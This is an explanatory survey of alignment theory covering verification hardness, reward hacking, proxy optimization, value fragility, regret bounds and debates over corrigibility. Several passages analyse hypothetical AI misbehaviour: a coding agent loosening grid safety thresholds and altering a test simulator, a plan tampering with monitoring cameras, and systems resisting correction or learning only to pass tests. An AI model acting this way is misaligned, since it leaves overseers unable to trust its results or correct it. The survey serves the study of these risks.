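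One of the two proofs relies on known theorems. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to check certain linear conditions on the inputs and outputs of a common type of neural network. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out a general method of checking. Agarwal notes that only the NP-hardness result applies to today's language models, because their context and precision are limited. The NP-hardness result is good evidence that no fast verifier can handle every network and every condition. Some non-trivial properties are still easy to check, although the paper claims that all of them are hard. For example, running a network once is enough to check whether its output is positive when all its inputs are zero.

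The other proof relies on a fast verifier being able to test only finitely many inputs. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 respond differently only to numbers in between, so a verifier that tests no such number must give both the same verdict. In general, n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems is in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier must reject aligned systems over a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

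But under the paper's definition, the verifier is given the system itself. In the example it could read θ directly, so the proof covers only verifiers that see only the outputs. The proof also depends on a sharp boundary. If the verifier must accept thresholds up to 0.01 and reject thresholds from 0.10 upwards, but may give either answer in between, one test at 0.05 is enough and the difficulty disappears. The NP-hardness of a gap problem, by contrast, persists when the cases in between are excluded.

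Agarwal also trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A fast, sound verifier certified this for sub-squares covering up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. This shows the weakness of that particular verifier, because an exact check is easy: the 32 units divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere, in which case the verifier was correct not to certify the whole region.

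The paper then classifies current safety methods by the property they give up, treating reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, as complete and tractable but not sound. This classification is an interpretation, and no theorem supports it. A follow-up, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), extends the trilemma to finite systems, using a class of problems thought to be harder than NP. Its hardness claim covers worst-case specifications and does not imply that every specification is intractable.

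### The RLHF trilemma

In the position paper *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) consider RLHF, in which a system learns a reward from people and then optimizes it. They assert that no such system can be representative, robust and tractable at once. A system is representative if its estimate of how much people value its behaviour, averaged over the population, is within ε of the truth. It is robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this average stays above a minimum despite disturbances such as corrupted data or a change in inputs. Their example of how people's values differ is a response that annotators in San Francisco find helpful because it is direct and annotators in Tokyo find harmful because it is impolite.

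Sahoo and colleagues say in the abstract that they prove that achieving ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001 for a global population takes a number of operations that grows exponentially with the number of context dimensions. The paper contains definitions and an "informal trilemma statement", but no proof of this bound and no reduction. They refer to "complexity sketches" that rely on worst-case reasoning, and say they have not tested where current systems stand.

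Their definitions do not obviously require exponential work. If people can score a system's behaviour between 0 and 1, then about 18,500 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population is. That average can hide the disagreement between San Francisco and Tokyo that motivated the definition. Robustness is defined over randomly drawn disturbances, and a system that handles 3,000 of them without failing has a failure rate below 0.001 with 95% confidence. Collecting 18,500 scores for each of the 3,000 disturbances would take about 55 million scores, which is a large number but not an exponential one.

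Sahoo and colleagues argue that the task is intractable by replacing the random disturbance with the worst possible one. They state that finding the worst disturbance is NP-hard for arbitrary sets of disturbances, but they don't show that it is NP-hard for those an RLHF system would meet. Finding a system that passes may still be much harder than checking one, but they don't prove this. Aran Nayebi has proved lower bounds for a related question, which is how much information people and AI systems must exchange to reach agreement.

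## The view that nearly right values are not enough

Some researchers think that an AI system could learn most of what people value and still produce a terrible outcome by optimizing for what it learned. On this view, the system learns and plans well, and the harm comes from the part of human values that its reward function misses rather than from a shortage of computing time.

### Leaving out one value

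In *Value is Fragile*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues that human values have many components and that losing a single one could make the future worthless. A system with almost all human values but no boredom, meaning no desire to avoid repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A system that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not the facts those feelings are about, could fill the universe with minds that feel they have made a discovery or helped a friend when they have done neither. Yudkowsky accepts that some omissions would do less damage, and claims only that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future worthless.

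One objection is that a very intelligent system would notice that endless repetition is pointless and correct its values. Yudkowsky replies that correcting values requires a standard for judging them, and that the standard people have in mind exists only in human brains, so the system would find nothing wrong by its own standard. Another objection is that boredom is useful, so any successful mind would have it. Yudkowsky answers that exploration is useful only up to a point, after which most optimizers would keep repeating the best option they had found.

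The argument works only if the missing component ends up at or near its lowest level and the other components are worth little without it. Suppose value has ten components, each scored from 0 to 1, and a system raises nine of them to 1 while the tenth falls to 0. The outcome is worth 0.9 if total value is the average of the ten scores, but 0 if it is their product. In the boredom example, multiplying seems closer to what people think, because a wonderful experience loses most of its worth when nothing else ever happens. But the essay gives no general way to tell which components multiply, and Yudkowsky refers readers to a long series of earlier posts for the full defence.

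*On the fragility of values*, a reply to this line of thought, considers a system that maximizes U + W, where U is a complete statement of human values and W is some other goal. If W can change the total by at most one unit, the system will never give up more than one unit of U to increase W. If one unit of U matters little, the resulting world is still good. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once they are fully stated, and fragile only while someone is defining them.

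This is close to the earlier result that regret is at most twice the uniform error, and it does not contradict Yudkowsky. A reward function without boredom gives the endlessly repeated experience a nearly perfect score, while people would score it near zero. The function's uniform error is therefore almost the whole scale, even though it includes almost every component of human values. Whether such a function is "nearly right" depends on whether one counts the components it includes or measures its error.

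### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, separately argues that getting values almost right may be worse than missing them completely. Nearly human values give a system a reason to create minds, which it may do badly, whereas a goal of only making paperclips does not. If people ask the system to fill the universe with happy creatures and its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, it might create vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. In a more extreme example, a system has a perfect copy of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it pursues whatever people consider worst, and the result is worse the more precisely the developers specified those values.

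People do make such errors. In 2016 an aide to the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked the technical staff whether an email urging a password change was real. A staff member meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate". Hackers then got into the chairman's account, whereas a garbled reply would have done no harm.

Tomasik describes the reversed sign as a toy example and expects ordinary safeguards, such as error-correcting memory and independent checks, to make such an error less likely. Tomasik also leaves open whether near misses would cause more suffering overall, since a paperclip maximizer might simulate suffering minds while doing its work. As with boredom, the error is small by only one measure. Reversing a sign changes a single symbol, but if rewards run from −1 to 1, it changes the score of the best possible outcome by 2, the largest possible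 uniform error.

### Attributes that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which a missing component must fall to its lowest level rather than stay where it was. In the paper's model, L attributes describe the state of the world, and people want more of each. The system optimizes a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one, whether a person wrote it or the system learned it. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute always uses up some of them. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

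Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles at some state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest level there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the optimization would not have settled.

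This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true reward below any level one cares to name:

1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the set of possible states with a true reward of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
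2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

If the first condition fails, a system can optimize at least one incomplete proxy indefinitely while the true reward keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Suppose a town has 100 units of water a day to divide between crops and drinking. The true reward is log₁₀(crop water) + log₁₀(drinking water), so a tenfold increase in either adds 1. The two logarithms are the theorem's attributes. The proxy depends only on crop water.

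| Crop water | Drinking water | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.40 |
| 80 | 20 | 3.20 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table. The true reward rises at first, but returns to its starting level at 80 units and then falls below it. Each further tenfold cut in the lowest possible supply of drinking water lowers the true reward by another 1, with no limit to the total loss.

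The result depends on diminishing returns and on the proxy leaving out drinking water entirely. If the true reward were the total amount of water used, it would stay at 100 however the system divided the water, and the omission would do no harm. If the proxy included the logarithm of drinking water with a hundredth of the correct weight, the system would settle at about 99 units for crops and 1 for drinking, even if it could allocate much less to drinking, and the true reward would be 1.99. With a tenth of the correct weight, the split would be about 91 to 9 and the true reward 2.92. These are real losses compared with 3.40, but they are bounded.

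Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. The true reward is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two. In their simulation, the true reward rises, levels off and then falls below where it started, and the same happens for every other pair of attributes. But this loss has a limit too. A proxy that weights its two attributes equally is highest when each is about 7.1 and the others are 0. The true reward is then 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20 when all four are 5. Pushing diversity below zero would free no resources, because its square would grow again.

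Peer reviewers questioned how much the theorems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) add. One wrote that the results depend heavily on the assumption that every attribute adds to the reward and uses up resources. Some valuable things, however, are by-products of others. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* pointed out that the modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide even though nobody is trying to maximize it. Similarly, if irrigating crops also refilled the town's wells, a system that optimized only for crops would not drive drinking water to its minimum.

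Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the set-up can prevent the loss. One requires the system to hold every omitted attribute constant, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in true reward. This can be too restrictive. In the town, all the water is in use, so holding drinking water at 80 leaves nothing to improve. Another reviewer for NeurIPS gave the example of a growing tree, which the system would have to keep cutting back to the same height.

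In the other change, a person updates the proxy as the world changes so that it always names the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. In the town, the person asks for more crop water until the split is even, then stops. Each step raises the true reward, as long as the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. The same reviewer objected that picking those attributes requires knowing the true reward function, and anyone who knew it could give it to the system directly. The objection is strongest for values that people would not think to check, but in the town the person needs to know much less than the whole reward function, only which use of water matters more at the moment.

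### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption about competing attributes and ask when raising a proxy could lower the true reward at all. A policy is a rule by which a system chooses its actions, and J(π) is the expected reward of policy π. A pair of reward functions, with expected rewards J₁ and J₂, is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

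J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is calculated from the proxy reward and J₂ from the true reward, a system that switches from π to π′ scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is the number of clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, then scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

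Skalse and colleagues prove that this almost always happens. A pair of reward functions is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, only if both rank all the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. But a finite set of policies always has other unhackable pairs, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

The theorem applies so broadly because random choices turn a small difference in scores into a difference in ranking. Suppose that outcomes A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and learned rewards of 1, 0.51 and 0. Both reward functions rank the outcomes in the same order. A lottery that gives A with probability 50.5% and C otherwise is worth 0.505 under both functions, which is more than B's true reward but less than its learned reward. A system that switches from the lottery to B therefore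 raises the learned reward and lowers the true one, so the pair of functions is hackable.

But the switch lowers the true reward by only 0.005, and a system that can choose freely will pick A, with zero regret. The theorem shows that harm is possible but doesn't show that it is large. It even applies to the set of policies whose true reward is within some small ε of the best, where no switch can lower the true reward by more than ε.

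Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking and that their definition is arguably too strict. They suggest that later work could count only cases where the true reward falls by more than some ε. Yet they write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". That does not follow, because safety depends on how much true reward the system loses, which the theorem does not measure.

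### How many bits a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) do address the size of the harm. They argue that a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe if it optimizes a fixed reward function that scores only outcomes, not how the system brings them about.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what people value. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from a system that understands its environment perfectly but optimizes a reward function with no information about human values. Such a system would rearrange the world to suit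 an arbitrary goal, so they expect the primordial value to be much lower than the contemporary one. A catastrophe is an expected true reward below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

On this definition, the danger comes from competence. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages few and passing simulated tests. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable agent might reduce outages by loosening the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would put the grid at serious risk of a major blackout. Developers could forbid either trick once they knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

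An outcome's attainability in a given environment is the highest probability with which any policy produces it. Their main theorem uses the average attainability over the environments that the system might face. A fully detailed outcome, such as one exact record of everything that happens on the grid for a year, has a very low average attainability because few environments allow that record.

Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome and V the catastrophe threshold. Let q be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the system gets when it optimizes the best uninformed reward function. Marklund and colleagues prove that a system can reach an expected true reward of V or more only if its reward function carries at least

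(1/p) · [V · log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable. It also assumes that the system finds the best policy for its reward function, although some functions that a system can learn to predict are infeasible to optimize.

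For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline q of 0.01, the expression in square brackets is 0.5 · log₂(50) + 0.5 · log₂(0.505), or 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33. Dividing by an attainability of one in a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified version of the model shows where this number comes from. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Only 1% of outcomes are safe. Each outcome gets one of a million labels at random. The environment picks one label, and the system can attain only outcomes with that label. The developer has to specify the reward function without knowing which label the environment will pick. To reach an expected reward of 0.5, the system's favourite outcome under each label has to be safe for half of the labels. A favourite picked without information has a 1% chance of being safe, and raising that chance to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits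 per label. The bits for the million labels add up because learning about one outcome gives no information about any other.

A choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons to supply 2.3 million bits. At four seconds each, which is typical for comparing the short video clips that Christiano and colleagues used, this comes to about 2,600 hours, or a little over a year of work for one person. Developers could easily afford that. If attainability were one in a billion, the same calculation would give 2.6 million hours.

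Marklund and colleagues propose much larger numbers. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the reward function might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices are unattainable. But the expression in square brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to write down. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, seven bits are enough to identify one. A terabyte corresponds to safe outcomes that are rarer than one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. Safe outcomes might be that rare among raw computer logs, since almost every possible log is gibberish. But nobody has to tell the system about each piece of gibberish separately, unless the reward of one gives no information about the reward of the next.

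### Limiting capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a reward function with very little information can still be useful to a system of limited capability. Their limited system starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best before it knows anything about the environment or the reward. It then shifts towards those with a higher learned reward, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(λ · its expected learned reward), so λ measures optimization pressure. With two such policies, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by λ. Both policies are equally likely when λ is 0, but when λ is 10, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a chance above 99.9%.

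Under the theorem, named Goldilocks' Law, for any limit on the number of bits, however low, there is a reward function within the limit and a positive λ that together beat the contemporary value. It requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true reward. A reward function that would lead to catastrophe under unlimited optimization may therefore still do some good under mild optimization.

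The theorem does not show how to find the right λ or how large the gain is, and the gain may be tiny with only a fraction of a bit to work with. It also does not show how quickly benefit turns into harm as λ grows, which depends on how common very large errors are in the learned reward. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a language model close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues note that this also limits how much good the system can do, and suggest letting people update the reward function while the system is working. Their result on catastrophe covers only reward functions that developers fix in advance.

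### Learning from similar outcomes

The bound of 2.3 million bits depends on the assumption that different outcomes have independent rewards. If they do, knowing how much people dislike one blackout does not help predict how they would feel about the same blackout a minute later, so the only way to learn the reward function is to ask about every outcome separately. Value learning relies on generalizing from outcomes people have judged to similar ones they have not, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption makes this impossible.

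Structure in people's values can greatly reduce the number of bits needed. If their values followed one of 1,024 known rules, ten bits would identify the rule, and so the reward of every outcome, no matter how many outcomes there were or how low their attainability was. If the true reward were a weighted sum of 1,000 known features, with 20 bits for each weight, 20,000 bits would be enough. Human values surely have less structure than either example, but they are far from random.

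Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the theorem, which sorts outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, and reaching any outcome in a cell counts as reaching the cell. They argue that this p may still be tiny, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments. If policies also have predictable results, the whole cell is no more attainable than any one of its outcomes.

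But two outcomes can be equally attainable without being attainable in the same environments. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the others. At least one of them is then attainable in 63% of environments. With the same threshold and baseline as before, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Many outcomes people care about seem closer to this case. Any exact record of a year on the electricity grid is almost impossible to bring about, but a huge number of records contain no major blackout, and a competent operator can usually achieve one of them.

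A bound of 3.7 bits means only that the theorem no longer shows that a safe reward function requires many bits. It does not show that 3.7 bits would be enough. The second version also assumes that the system already knows which outcomes belong together, so Yudkowsky's worry applies again. A system that sorted outcomes by how people feel would put a real discovery in the same cell as an imaginary one, and it could not learn the difference from any number of judgments about whole cells.

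## The view that nearly right values can be enough

Other researchers expect an AI system with slightly wrong values to do almost as well as one with the right values. If "slightly wrong" means a small uniform error, a short proof shows they are correct. Some also expect people to repair larger errors, as long as the system accepts correction.

### Why regret is at most twice the uniform error

Suppose the learned reward r̂ is within e of the true reward r on every plan. Let A be the plan with the highest true reward, and let B be the plan the system chooses, which has the highest learned reward.

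1. r(B) ≥ r̂(B) − e, because the learned reward overrates B by at most e.
2. r̂(B) ≥ r̂(A), because the system chose B.
3. r̂(A) ≥ r(A) − e, because the learned reward underrates A by at most e.

Together these give r(B) ≥ r(A) − 2e, and the loss can be as large as 2e. For example, if e is 0.01 and the true rewards of A and B are 0.52 and 0.50, the learned reward may be 0.51 for both, and a system that breaks the tie in favour of B loses 0.02. But the proof holds for any number of plans and any amount of searching, so stronger optimization cannot raise the loss above 2e.

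Real optimizers often miss the top-scoring plan. If the system settles for a plan within s of the highest learned reward, line 2 becomes r̂(B) ≥ r̂(A) − s, and the loss is at most 2e + s. Hardness of approximation affects s, which can be large even when e is zero. For example, suppose the reward is known to be the fraction of Håstad's linear equations that a plan satisfies, so e is zero. Håstad's theorem implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee satisfying 51% of the equations whenever 99% can be satisfied, so none can guarantee an s of 0.48 or less.

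### Decisions over many steps

When a system makes a long sequence of decisions, developers usually discount later rewards. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total is at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the total can range from 0 to 100.

Suppose the learned reward is within e of the truth at every step. For any fixed policy, the error in the total discounted reward is at most e + γe + γ²e + …, or e/(1 − γ). The same three-line argument, applied to policies instead of plans, gives a loss of at most 2e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 on the scale of 100.

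This assumes that the system predicts the effects of its actions perfectly. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives how large the error can be when it does not. If the system's model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state at each step, its estimate of a policy's total reward can be off by about 50. Doubling this to bound the loss gives about 100.5, which is more than the whole scale. Even with an exact reward, the bound is 99.5. In the worst case, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step and another gives none. The two models differ mainly in whether there is a small chance at each step of moving permanently from the first state to the second. Over a hundred steps, that chance affects the total far more than a 1% error in the reward does.

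The guarantee also depends on which quantity the tolerance applies to. Many systems learn the long-run value of each situation rather than the reward for each step. If a system always takes the action that looks best by these estimates, its loss is at most 2γe/(1 − γ), where e is now the largest error in long-run value, as Singh and Yee (1994) prove in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. An error of 1 on the scale of 100 is again a 1% tolerance, but the bound is 198, which is more than the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. The bound is this large because the system can repeat a slightly bad choice at every step. If the system's choice at each step also falls short of the best-looking action by up to s, the loss can grow by a further s/(1 − γ), as Mahajan (2023) shows in *Upper bounds on policy loss*.

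### A small expected loss can include ruin

A risky plan's reward here means its expected reward, so all these guarantees limit the average loss. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and ruin is worth 0. A plan certain to deliver 99 has an expected value of 99, and so does a plan with a 99% chance of the best future and a 1% chance of ruin. A guarantee of 99% of the best expected value allows either plan.

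The risk a guarantee allows depends on how bad ruin is. If ruin is D worse than the best plan, and no outcome is better than the best plan, then a loss of at most L limits the chance of ruin to L/D. With L = 2 and D = 100, the limit is 2%. If people consider ruin a hundred times worse, so that D is 10,000, the same L limits the chance to 0.02%. But the range of rewards is now a hundred times as wide. If the error grows in proportion, L rises to 200 and the limit is 2% again. Stating the tolerance as a percentage of the range therefore gives no extra protection against worse forms of ruin.

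Developers could deliberately score ruin far below its true value. This helps if the system recognizes ruinous outcomes, but if every useful plan carries a slight risk of ruin, a large enough penalty makes the system reject them all. Small risks also add up over repeated decisions. If each decision carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, ruin is more likely than not within 69 decisions.

A policy can satisfy the bound and still end in ruin, because discounting gives distant rewards little weight. With γ = 0.99, all the reward a system could collect after step 390 is worth less than 2 on the scale of 100. A policy that acts perfectly for 390 steps and then collects no reward ever again therefore satisfies the bound of 2. If each step is a day, the collapse comes after about 13 months. Singh and Yee similarly warn that when the only aim is to reach a distant goal, a policy that never reaches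 it may score almost as well as one that does.

### Moving the zero point

An approximation ratio has a further problem, because it changes when the zero of the scale moves. Suppose a system proposes a coin toss between ruin and the best future, while the status quo is worth 60 on a scale from 0 for ruin to 100 for the best future. Adding a constant to every reward changes none of the preferences, but it changes the ratio:

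| Zero point | Ruin | Status quo | Coin toss | Best future | Coin toss / best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin | 0 | 60 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Status quo | −60 | 0 | −10 | 40 | −25% |
| 4,900 below ruin | 4,900 | 4,960 | 4,950 | 5,000 | 99% |

In every row the coin toss is 50 worse than the best future and 10 worse than doing nothing, yet in the last row it reaches 99% of the best possible value.

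The camera problem shows the same effect in complexity theory. Suppose 100 junctions form 50 separate pairs, each joined by one corridor. Fifty cameras are enough, and the simple routine uses 100, which meets its guarantee of at most twice the minimum. If the manager instead counts the junctions left without cameras, the best layout leaves 50 and the routine leaves none, so the ratio of the routine's result to the best is zero. Complexity theorists choose what to count before they prove anything, but in value learning, comparisons between plans do not determine what to count.

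An additive guarantee, such as a loss of at most 2, doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is, but it still depends on the size of the unit. Assigning numbers to ruin and the status quo fixes both, and also shows how demanding a guarantee must be. If ruin is 0, the best future is 100 and people value the status quo at 99.5, because they have much to lose and comparatively little to gain, then a guarantee of 99% allows the system to leave them worse off than if they had never switched it on.

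### How different can values be?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that small differences between the values of an AI system and a person need not be catastrophic. People's values already differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values are therefore a region rather than a point, and letting a system with values inside that region decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other human decide it. Grace adds that incentives lead many people with objectionable values to behave acceptably, though this probably works less well on very capable systems. So even if developers cannot align a system perfectly, they might get close enough to avoid disaster, though Grace notes that nobody knows how close that is.

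Grace expects the distance to be small, since people also learn their values partly from examples, and developers can give a system more examples than any child gets. Grace makes an exception for a system that develops its own goal and pretends to share the intended one during training, because its values could be almost anything.

One reply is that people's values may seem similar only because nobody has acted on them with enough power to reveal the differences. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering. Both would fund a painkiller. But a classical utilitarian would value a universe with 100 units of happiness and one of suffering at 99, while a negative utilitarian would value it at −1 and prefer an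 empty universe. Grace answers that anyone who expects such large losses from small differences should also fear a future that other people control, and so has a problem more general than AI. This answers the claim that AI is a special danger, but does not show that the loss would be small.

Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's example of a system without boredom, comparing a description of human values that omits boredom to a drawing of a face that omits the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but neural networks trained on photographs almost never generate a face without one. Grace suspects the example seemed more relevant in 2009, when people imagined writing values down by hand.

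The analogy supports the claim that learned values will be close to human ones in typical cases. But a network that generates faces imitates its training data, while an optimizer is more like a search through all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest. That image may not look like a face, because the search also finds the detector's mistakes. In the same way, a reward function with a small average error can still cause large regret. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) accepts that minor flaws could matter a great deal in a system that optimizes extremely hard for long-term consequences, but replies that developers need not aim to build such a system.

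### Plans that nobody has seen

To use the regret bound, a developer has to know the uniform error, which nobody can measure directly on outcomes that no one has seen or imagined. Singh and Yee acknowledge a version of this problem, since measuring the error in their bound requires already knowing the optimal values. They offer a substitute that developers can compute from how much the estimates change after one more round of planning. The substitute detects planning mistakes, but if the rewards are learned, the estimates can be perfectly consistent with a wrong reward.

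Assumptions about the structure of values can extend a guarantee from checked plans to unseen ones. Suppose the true and learned rewards are both weighted sums of the same 30 yes-or-no features. A developer checks the plan with none of the features and the 30 plans with one feature each, and finds an error of at most e on all 31. The error on any of the billion or so other combinations is then at most 59e, because the errors on those 31 plans determine the errors on all the others. The guarantee fails if people care about a 31st feature that nobody listed, which is the error Yudkowsky fears.

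Developers may also not need the learned reward to be accurate for every plan. The proof of the regret bound uses the error at only two plans, the best one and the one the system chose. Developers ask for accuracy everywhere only because nobody knows in advance which plans those will be. As in the million-plan example, people can wait for the system to propose a plan, check only that one, and compare it with the status quo instead of the unknown best plan. If the learned reward is exact for the status quo and overrates the proposed plan by at most e, the plan is at most e worse than the status quo.

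But a plan that included tampering with the cameras people use to monitor its results could look excellent to them, and checking more carefully through the same cameras would not help.

### The basin of corrigibility

So far the reward function has stayed fixed. In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) argues that developers can tolerate larger errors if the system helps to fix them. A corrigible system, in this broad sense, helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes and stay in control. It does so because it acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which include having an off switch that works.

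The first of the argument's two steps is that some human wishes are easy to predict. A system does not need an accurate model of human values to predict that people want to be able to turn it off and do not want it to lie to them. Christiano thinks that judging whether a proposed action would mislead someone is easier than devising the deception, so more capable systems should get better at judging this.

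The other step is that the remaining errors shrink over time. Most systems would want their successors to share their own preferences, including the mistaken ones, but a corrigible system wants its successors to share the overseer's. Even if it knows the overseer's preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction. Systems that start anywhere inside it move towards the bottom, so developers only have to build one that starts inside.

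Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system accepts correction if its error is below 0.2, and that each round of correction halves the error. A system that starts at 0.16 reaches 0.01 after four rounds, and the limit on its regret falls from 0.32 to 0.02. But making a system more capable can introduce new errors. If each round also adds 0.05, the error settles at 0.1, which is still in the basin. If each round adds 0.15, a system that starts at 0.04 goes to 0.17 and then to 0.235, where it stops accepting correction. The argument therefore depends on how wide the basin is and whether correction keeps up with new errors.

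The regret bound gives a condition for being inside the basin. If people dislike resistance to correction so much that every plan involving it is more than 2e worse than the best plan, a system that picks the plan with the highest learned reward will not resist. This requires the learned reward to be accurate for plans that involve resistance, and developers will have seen few of those.

Christiano concedes that the basin does not exist for every system. If a system cooperates only because cooperation serves its own long-term values, a slight difference from the overseer's values could make the two adversaries. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) examines whether human values have such a basin. Christiano also grants that a system which has learned to be corrigible may stop behaving that way in unfamiliar situations, and suggests training it on situations that people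 design to make it fail.

### Flaws that appear after testing

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that this kind of failure defeats the plan. Gillen compares it to building a new type of cargo ship when the only place to test it is a lake. The builders soon find and fix leaks and drag, but no test on the lake can show whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Without a theory of how storms and rust differ from conditions on the lake, they will run out of visible problems to fix while the dangerous ones remain.

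The severe test for an AI system comes after it has run several large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen gives examples of flaws that might appear only then. A system might defer to its overseer only while it thinks the overseer knows more, so it would seem obedient until it knew more than the overseer. Developers usually fix bad behaviour by adding examples of it to the training data. This may remove the cause, or it may only teach the system to pass the test, which removes the developers' evidence of the flaw. Gillen concludes that the plan is "near guaranteed to fail".

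Readers of the post asked why a system could not notice such a problem as it arose and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen agreed that this was possible, particularly if the system's view of its overseer changed gradually, but expected most changes to be too sudden. Gillen's example was that people who notice they no longer endorse a habit usually notice it suddenly. One reader answered that people often take years to give up such a habit, and that loss of religious faith tends to happen in stages. Gillen agreed that the religious comparison was decent and said the overseer would be like a pastor trying to catch the doubts in time.

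Other critics doubt that there is a basin at all. In *Any corrigibility naysayers outside of MIRI?*, Max Harms reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think corrigibility is so unnatural for an intelligent system that no basin exists in practice. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) sets out MIRI's case that such systems usually resist correction. A commenter on that post objected that pessimists count every AI that is hard to steer as evidence for their view, but do not change their minds when the cause turns out to be mundane and easy to fix.

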